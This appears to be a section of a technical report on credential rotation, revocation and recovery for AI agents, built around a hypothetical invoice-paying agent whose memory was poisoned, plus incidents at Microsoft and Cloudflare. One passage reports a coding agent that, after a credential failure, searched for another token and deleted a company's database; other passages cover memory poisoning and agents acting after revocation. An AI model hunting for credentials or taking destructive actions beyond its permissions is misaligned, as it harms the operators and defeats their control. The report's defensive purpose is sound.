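*SAM's Journal*, the blog of a platform that runs coding agents, understates this risk. The platform once gave any session with an outdated refresh token only a short-lived access token, which made the second of two Codex sessions crash. It now accepts the old refresh token during a five-minute grace period. The code in the post returns the current refresh token to anyone who presents the old one in that period, and the current token still works after the period ends. Yet the post says that a thief with a stolen old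 token gets at most five more minutes of access and cannot obtain new refresh tokens afterwards.

Even without a grace period, reuse detection has a gap, because it works only once both the thief and the agent have used their copies of the refresh token. A thief who waits until the invoice agent has finished for the day can keep refreshing all night, until the agent's next request reveals the theft.

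The IETF's other permitted method is to tie the refresh token to a private key. The server then doesn't have to replace the token at every use, which removes the race among sessions that share the key. A company can also leave refreshing to a single program. When the agent framework OpenClaw runs Codex on a user's subscription, OpenClaw keeps the refresh token and gives Codex only a short-lived access token. Codex requests another from OpenClaw when a server rejects the current one. The broker can handle refreshing for the invoice agent in the same way, but if the company runs two copies of the broker for reliability, each copy needs its own login or the race returns.

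### What short lifetimes demand of the issuer

Someone also has to run the server that issues all these tokens. Agents usually renew before expiry, to leave time for retries. If N agents each renew after a fraction f of a token's lifetime L, the server receives

N/(fL)

requests per second, with L in seconds. If it fails, every agent can keep working for at least (1 − f)L. For 10,000 agents that renew at half-life:

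| Token lifetime | Renewals per second | Outage that every agent survives | No agent works after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.2 | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 1 hour | 5.6 | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 5 minutes | 67 | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |

The loss of slack is a more serious problem than the load, since an ordinary server can handle 67 small requests a second. An issuer outage as long as R2's would stop every agent with one-hour tokens but none with one-day tokens. Renewing later reduces the load but leaves less slack. If agents with five-minute tokens renewed at 75% of the lifetime, the server would receive 44 requests a second, and the first agents would fail 75 seconds into an outage.

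Renewal load can also peak well above the average. If all 10,000 agents log in together after an outage, their tokens will all need renewal at the same time. WorkOS recommends moving each renewal by a random amount, up to 5% of the token's lifetime in either direction. This spreads the renewals over six minutes for one-hour tokens, or about 28 a second, but over only 30 seconds for five-minute tokens, or about 333 a second.

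An agent can also make a short outage worse by treating a failed token refresh as the end of its login. WorkOS advises developers to retry after a timeout or server error and to require a new login only when the server reports that the refresh token is no longer valid. Earlier versions of several WorkOS libraries logged the user out after any failed refresh. Anthropic fixed a similar bug in remote sessions of Claude Code in March 2026.

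For payments, the company may accept less slack. If the invoice agent needs a new token for every payment, it can't pay anyone while the issuer is down. An outage of 67 minutes would delay about 56 of its 400 daily payments. The company could finish them later that day, and most suppliers would hardly notice. It should not let the agent pay with an expired token during an outage, because an attacker could then get around expiry by overloading the issuer.

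### Clocks and cached keys

Expiry works only if the issuer's and receiving service's clocks roughly match. If the bank's clock is three minutes ahead of the issuer's, a five-minute token stops working after two minutes. The agent renews it only after two and a half minutes, so its payments fail for 30 seconds in every cycle. If the bank's clock is three minutes behind, the bank accepts the token for eight minutes. A service can tolerate small differences, but a one-minute tolerance adds 20% to the life of a five-minute token and less than 2% to that of a one-hour token.

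Agents can allow for slow clocks and slow requests by treating a token as expired a little early. WorkOS calls a margin of five minutes a reasonable default. That margin covers the whole lifetime of a five-minute token, so the agent would treat every new token as already expired. This may have happened in Claude Code. According to a release note copied in Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes*, the program was refreshing five-minute tokens before every request to some tool servers, and it now uses short-lived tokens for half their lifetime.

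The issuer's own signing key needs a different kind of overlap, because the bank checks tokens with a stored copy of the matching public key. If the issuer starts signing with a new key before the bank has fetched the public half, the bank will reject genuine tokens. Suppose banks update their copies once a day and tokens last an hour. The issuer should publish the new public key at least a day before first signing with the new key, and keep the old one published for at least an hour after last signing with the old key. Once the issuer removes the old public key, some banks will still accept it for up to a day, until they update their copies. This is harmless in a routine rotation, but if the old private key was stolen, the thief can keep forging tokens during that time.

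### Tasks that stop halfway

A credential can fail between two steps that must both be completed. If the invoice agent pays Norland £4,180 and its ledger token then stops working, the money has gone but the ledger still shows the invoice as unpaid. Another session may try to pay it again. The broker can prevent the second payment by allowing only one per purchase order, but someone still has to correct the ledger.

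Coding agents can also leave work half-finished. In *Claude keeps logging out*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user describes Apple's programming tool Xcode crashing while Claude was working. After restarting, Xcode had lost the login and the chat history, so the user couldn't resume and was left with partial changes that were hard to undo.

One remedy is to renew credentials before the work begins. SynapseAI's *RFC* reposts a description of a tool that forces a refresh before starting a batch of Claude Code sessions, so that the batch can finish before the token needs another refresh. This also avoids the refresh race, but only if the batch finishes in time. For the invoice agent, the host could check before each payment that the ledger is accepting entries, and record each completed step so that a later session can continue from there.

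### Agents that look for another credential

Frequent rotation makes an agent more likely to end up with a credential that doesn't work. If one rotation in 10,000 fails, a credential rotated monthly will fail about once in 830 years, and one rotated hourly will fail about once in 14 months. A group of 10,000 agents with hourly credentials would have about one failure an hour.

A model working on a task may try to work around such a failure. After a credential mismatch, the coding agent at PocketOS searched for another token and then deleted the company's database. A minor rotation error can have the same result if an agent can run commands on a machine that holds other credentials.

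Ordinary software sometimes switches credentials by design. In November, Anthropic (2026) added a warning for Claude Code users whose subscription login ends while a second login is available. The program continues with the second login, which charges the work to the company's developer account. That may cause only an unexpected bill, but falling back to an administrator's login could give an agent much wider access when something has already gone wrong.

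The company should therefore assign one credential to each kind of action and let the action fail if its credential fails. The host can tell the model that payments are unavailable, without revealing which credential failed, and alert a person. The company should also remove other credentials from the agent's reach. In March 2026, Claude Code gained an optional setting that strips Anthropic's and cloud providers' credentials from the environment of the commands it runs, but the setting doesn't cover tokens in files.

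### Microsoft's 2016 signing key

After a rotation causes an outage, a company may decide that rotating is riskier than not rotating. Microsoft did so with the keys that sign login tokens for its consumer accounts. According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major incidents, staff replaced these keys rarely and by hand. They stopped altogether in 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. Microsoft had automated rotation for its business accounts but not yet for its consumer accounts, though it planned to. The responsible teams received no alerts about the age of the active keys.

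One key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but postponed this because of difficulties with other security work on the system. In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which the panel describes as affiliated with China, was using the key to forge login tokens. A separate flaw let tokens signed with a consumer key open business mailboxes. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

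Short-lived tokens were no defence, because anyone who holds the signing key can make new ones. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, eight days after the State Department reported suspicious activity. It also cleared cached data in its other systems to invalidate credentials derived from the key.

Retiring the key on schedule would have made that copy useless two years before the attack, provided that every system stopped accepting the key. Retiring it might not have kept Storm-0558 out, because nobody has established how the group obtained the key. Microsoft suspects the theft was linked to the group's 2021 intrusion into its corporate network but found no specific evidence. If the group had lasting access to where Microsoft stored its keys, it could have taken the replacement too, though a second theft would have given Microsoft another chance to notice.

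Stopping rotation after an outage is a reasonable emergency measure, but the company needs a date for resuming it and an alarm that goes off if rotation hasn't resumed by then. Manual rotation also gets riskier when it is done rarely, because staff have less practice and the systems around the key have had longer to change.

### The credentials Cloudflare missed

A company that rotates nearly all its credentials can still leave an attacker a way in. In October 2023, an intruder at Okta obtained thousands of Cloudflare's credentials, and Cloudflare set out to replace them all. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that staff missed the credentials for one access token and three service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people, because they wrongly believed these were unused.

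The intruder began trying them on 14 November and reached Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database the next day. They opened pages and tickets on topics including secret rotation and Cloudflare's response to the Okta intrusion. They also created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, so they could get back in if Cloudflare disabled the stolen one. By the time Cloudflare removed them on 24 November, they had viewed 120 source code repositories and prepared 76 of them for download. Cloudflare found no sign that they had reached customer data or its global network. It then replaced more than 5,000 production credentials and reinstalled every machine in that network.

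With so many credentials, even careful staff will probably miss some. If they handle each of 5,000 correctly with a probability of 99.9%, they miss five on average, and the chance that they miss none is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. An employee's belief that a credential is unused is also weak evidence. The service that accepts it may have a record of its last use, and if not, the company can disable it and see what breaks. In any case, if staff believe a leaked credential is unused, they have a reason to delete it, since deleting it should then disrupt nothing.

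Automatic expiry doesn't depend on a complete list. The intruder first tried the credentials 27 days after the Okta compromise. If all four had expired within two weeks of issue, none of the stolen copies would have worked. The programs that relied on the credentials would also have had to renew them regularly, which would have shown Cloudflare that they were in use.

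## Revoking authority and recovering after a compromise

A credential expires at a time its issuer set in advance. A company that learns someone has stolen a token or poisoned an agent's memory can seldom wait that long. It can revoke the credential early, but this works only once the revocation reaches the services that accept the credential.

### Checking tokens offline or with the issuer

When the invoice agent requests a payment, the bank can check the agent's token offline, using a stored public key and the bank's own clock. This is fast and works even if the issuer is down. But the bank can't tell if the company has revoked the token, so a revoked token works until it expires. The bank can instead ask the issuer about the token at every request, which is called introspection. The company can then cancel a token at once, but every payment has to wait for the issuer's reply.

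Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, consider this delay acceptable in most cases. It is acceptable for the invoice agent because, if each check takes 50 milliseconds, its 400 daily payments wait a total of 20 seconds.

Several designs fall between the two:

- **Short lifetimes.** The bank checks tokens offline, but each lasts only five minutes and the issuer refuses to renew a revoked one.
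- **Status lists.** The issuer publishes the status of many tokens in one file, which the bank downloads every few minutes. At one bit per token, a million tokens take up 125 kilobytes. The issuer also doesn't learn which token the bank is checking. The IETF has approved a standard for this, *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026), which was awaiting publication in November.
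- **Chain checks.** Each token names its parent, and the bank checks every token back to the clerk's. Revoking the invoice agent's token then also disables its sub-agents' tokens.
- **Heartbeats.** In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026), a parent agent regularly issues proof that it is still running. If the proofs stop, its sub-agents' credentials lapse. The bank needs only a stored key and a clock to check this.

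| Method | When the bank starts refusing a revoked token | Delay added to each payment | If the issuer is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, one-hour token | Within an hour | None | Payments continue until the token expires |
| Offline, five-minute token | Within 5 minutes | None, except at renewal | Payments stop within 5 minutes |
| Status list, downloaded every 5 minutes | Within about 5 minutes | None | The bank uses an old list or refuses payments |
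| Heartbeat | When the last proof goes stale | None | Sub-agents continue while the parent sends proofs |
| Chain check | At the next payment | One check per link | The bank refuses payments or accepts them unchecked |
| Introspection | At the next payment | One check | The bank refuses payments or accepts them unchecked |

For payments, the bank should refuse any token it can't check, just as it should refuse an expired token during an outage.

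*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) simulated these choices with 1,000 gateways, the programs that check an agent's calls before they reach a tool. The operator's revocation messages failed to reach a fifth of the gateways. Introspection took 600 messages per gateway, and refusing unchecked calls cut availability for legitimate users by 20%. Reading a shared revocation log every ten seconds took 6 messages per gateway, but each gateway let through about 50 calls on revoked authority. Sending revocations directly, with other gateways and a log supplying any that were missed, took 8 messages and reduced those calls to about one per gateway.

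Revocation also helps only if someone uses it. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) examined web certificates that were still valid after their domain names had expired. Hardly anyone revoked them, though the few revocations removed a median of 82 days, or 92%, of the time left. Short lifetimes are therefore a useful backstop even when the bank can check with the issuer.

### Delivered but not enforced

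An issuer may report a revocation as complete while some services still accept the token. Liu and colleagues divide the process into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, queues a message, and gets an acknowledgement from the receiving server, which then stores the message. Every gateway must then start refusing the token, and no further action may go through.

One test of the gap between storing a revocation and enforcing it used 16 machines, with two receiving servers that each passed revocations to four gateways. When the link between one server and its gateways was blocked, the server still acknowledged and stored every revocation, but its gateways let through 112 of 225 calls, and all 112 changed a file or a database. That share follows from the test's layout and doesn't show how often such failures happen.

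In a second test, a live agent based on GPT-4.1 mini chose its own calls. When the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 more calls across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. Without enforcement, it made 344 more calls and 145 changes. The agent rarely completed its tasks, so these numbers are a poor guide to typical damage, but they show that an acknowledgement is weak evidence that an agent has stopped. After revoking the invoice agent's token, the company should send a harmless request with it to each service and confirm that the service refuses.

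### Work that outlives the token

Even if every service refuses the token, work that the agent has already started may continue. Suppose the invoice agent has exchanged its token for another one, given a job to its scanning sub-agent, and put three payments in the bank's overnight queue. The bank checked the token when it accepted those payments and may not check it again before sending the money. Stopping the agent's program may not stop these actions. Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that in all six agent frameworks tested, an action could still go through after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

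Revoking everything that descends from the token can cut off too much or too little. Revoking the scanning sub-agent stops legitimate work if an expenses agent also uses it. If the sub-agent has passed a job to another company's agent, a revocation limited to the first company's systems does not reach that agent.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for finding exactly the agents that should lose authority:

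T = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here G is the network of delegations, e is the withdrawn delegation, and reach(G) is the set of agents connected to a trusted starting point, such as the clerk, by valid delegations. The backslash means "without". T therefore contains the agents that had authority only through e. In 500 recorded runs of LangGraph workflows, there were 320 cases where revoking all descendants would have cut off a shared agent, and the rule preserved that agent's authority in all of them.

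If the invoice and expenses agents withdraw their delegations to the scanning sub-agent at the same time, a system that checks each withdrawal separately will revoke nothing, because each check still counts the other delegation. The system has to remove both delegations before recalculating the sub-agent's authority.

After a compromise, though, valid authority from another source isn't enough reason to trust an agent. The scanning sub-agent may have stored false data from the invoice agent, so the company may want to suspend the sub-agent even if its authority is still valid.

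### Root-scoped quiescence

In September 2026, Zhu and Wang, in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, proposed a way to establish that nothing started under a withdrawn permission can still take effect. They call this state root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant of authority, such as the clerk's permission to clear the invoices. A shutdown has five steps:

1. The company permanently retires the current version of the grant. From then on, nobody can issue or widen authority under it.
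2. Each service that can act on the grant, such as the bank or the ledger, installs a fence. This is a lasting rule that rejects any new action under the retired version.
3. Each service accounts for everything that could still carry the old authority, including tokens, tasks, queued messages, timers and reservations. It issues receipts for actions that it accepted before the fence.
4. A coordinator matches every message between services with its outcome at the other end. Otherwise the ledger could report an empty outbox just before sending a payment request, and the bank could report an empty inbox just before receiving it. Both reports would be true, and the payment would still go through.
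5. A verifier examines the evidence and returns one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closed ("quiescent") | Every item has ended, can no longer act, has a receipt showing that the service accepted it before the fence, or now relies on separate valid authority | The bank has cancelled two queued payments and has a receipt for a third that it had already accepted |
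| Open ("not quiescent") | Evidence that something can still act, or that a service accepted an action after its fence | A payment is still in the overnight queue |
| Unknown ("indeterminate") | Missing or conflicting evidence, with no known open item | The bank can't say whether it accepted a payment during a network failure |

An open or unknown verdict never becomes closed just because time has passed. A closed verdict doesn't mean the company has recovered any money.

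Zhu and Wang tested the design with 17 cases on a local ledger, without a real bank or cloud service. In the most informative cases, a worker program had already scheduled an action before the shutdown began. When the controller only cancelled the task, the worker acknowledged the cancellation, but the action still went through in two out of two cases. It also went through when the controller retired the grant without installing a fence. With a fence, the ledger rejected the action in both cases. It also did so after a restart and when another process had been working from old records.

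All 17 cases ended as expected, and a separately written checker confirmed the results. The checker also rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered, even though they had recalculated the hashes to match. The tests support the logic of the design, but they don't show that it works with existing services. The design needs a complete list of the services involved, and each service has to offer a fence and a full account of pending work. If a bank offers neither, the verdict will remain "unknown" and the company will have to phone the bank.

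### When to suspend an agent

To suspend an agent, the company needs a record of the agent that is separate from its tokens. Surapani and colleagues propose four states for that record. For the invoice agent, they could work like this:

| State | What the agent can do | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | Nothing yet | Its owner, purpose and permitted tools |
| Active | Obtain tokens and act | The same, with a log of its actions |
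| Suspended | Nothing, until someone restores or retires it | Everything, for investigation |
| Retired | Nothing, permanently | The record and logs, for audits |

Surapani and colleagues list events that should lead to revocation, including memory poisoning, leaked credentials, detected injections, unusual call patterns, and changes to the prompt or model. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) adds a failed check of the agent's software or hardware and a break in the chain of its action records. The list also includes completed tasks, which require only ending that task's token.

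Automatic suspension can be fast. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a gateway that offered attacking agents a decoy credential and cut off any agent that used it. Three agents lost access within a minute of receiving the decoy, and the gateway refused their next 58 requests. But the gateway also cut off a legitimate agent that tried the decoy even though its instructions contained the correct key.

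The operator should hold one payment, rather than suspend the invoice agent, when the evidence is weak, such as a classifier flagging an email, because most alarms are false. The operator should suspend the agent when the evidence is strong, such as the use of a decoy or a confirmed false supplier record.

*OpenAgenet* (2026) distinguishes restoring a suspended credential from issuing a new one. Restoring it is reasonable after a false alarm, but after a real compromise the company should retire the old identity and create another.

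### Recovering the invoice agent

Suppose Norland phones at 14:00 to say its £4,180 invoice is unpaid. The clerk finds the money went to the account ending 7302. A month ago, a false email led to a change in the account number in the agent's notes, and the clerk later approved the new account after rereading that email. The supplier register still lists the correct account, ending 7715. Twelve payments are waiting, including £3,960 for Norland.

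The clerk should ask the bank to recall the £4,180 immediately. The rest of the recovery goes in this order:

1. **Suspend the agent.** The issuer stops giving it tokens and the credential broker refuses its calls. Staff disconnect its machine but leave it running, because the current context may exist only in working memory.
2. **Stop queued payments.** Staff hold the 12 payments in the broker and ask the bank about any that it has accepted but not yet sent.
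3. **Revoke the tokens and their descendants.** These include the refresh token, the scanning sub-agent's token and any token held by a scheduled job. Staff then check that each service refuses them.
4. **Preserve the evidence.** Staff copy the logs, notes and current context to storage that the agent can't change. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends isolating affected records and saving their history before deleting anything.
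5. **Repair the memory.** Staff withdraw the false record and everything derived from it, then rebuild what they can from the supplier register. They also cancel the clerk's approval of 7302 and clear any saved plans or search indexes that contain it.
6. **Review past actions.** At 400 payments a day, the agent has made about 8,000 in the 20 working days since the email. Software can compare their account numbers with the register, so that staff investigate only the mismatches. Staff also check what the agent emailed and which other agents copied its notes. If they find another false record, they return to step 5.
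7. **Issue a new identity.** The agent gets a new name, private key and certificate, with low payment limits at first. Staff remove the old identity from every access list. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a compromised identity may otherwise keep its registration and trusted connections after revocation.

Step 5 needs a test before the agent returns to work. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) examined five memory systems and found that none reliably kept revoked facts from the agent. Two of them ranked a revoked rule above its replacement, though one did so only with a non-default setting, and agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. False content can also return from summaries and copies, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026). Chen and colleagues found that repairs can also remove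 legitimate memories.

While the repaired agent has no access to the bank, the company can give it a genuine Norland invoice and see which account it proposes. The company should repeat this with other suppliers' invoices to check that the repair hasn't damaged those suppliers' records.

Few developers publish a recovery procedure this specific. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public documents and other materials about agents and found a clear account of recovery or rollback in only two and a partial account in another 38. Some companies may have unpublished procedures.

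### If new credentials come first

Suppliers are waiting for their money while the agent is suspended, and issuing new credentials takes only a few minutes. Suppose the company revokes every old token, empties the queue, and at 14:20 restarts the agent with a new identity but the same notes. The agent works through the 12 invoices again at its usual rate of one every 72 seconds. When it reaches the fifth, from Norland, it looks up Norland's profile, finds 7302 and proposes a payment. The broker accepts it because the clerk's approval still stands, and at 14:26 another £3,960 goes to the attacker.

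The new credential has worked as designed. The agent then saves a note that it has paid Norland at 7302, which makes the false account number look better supported and gives staff another record to correct. The payment log is now split between two identities, so a search under the old name would miss the second theft.

Telling an agent about a mistake won't reliably stop it from acting on the same false memory again. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes how an agent can repeat a mistake after a user corrects it, because the false memory is still in storage and the agent retrieves it in a later task. The poisoned records in *MemoryGraft* (2025) likewise kept influencing agents across sessions until someone cleaned or rebuilt the memory.

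If an attacker has only copied a token, as in the Drift case, the company can issue new credentials as soon as it has fixed the leak. But at 14:20 the company may not know whether the attacker also changed the agent's memory. Until it knows, the clerk can pay urgent invoices by hand, using account numbers from the supplier register.
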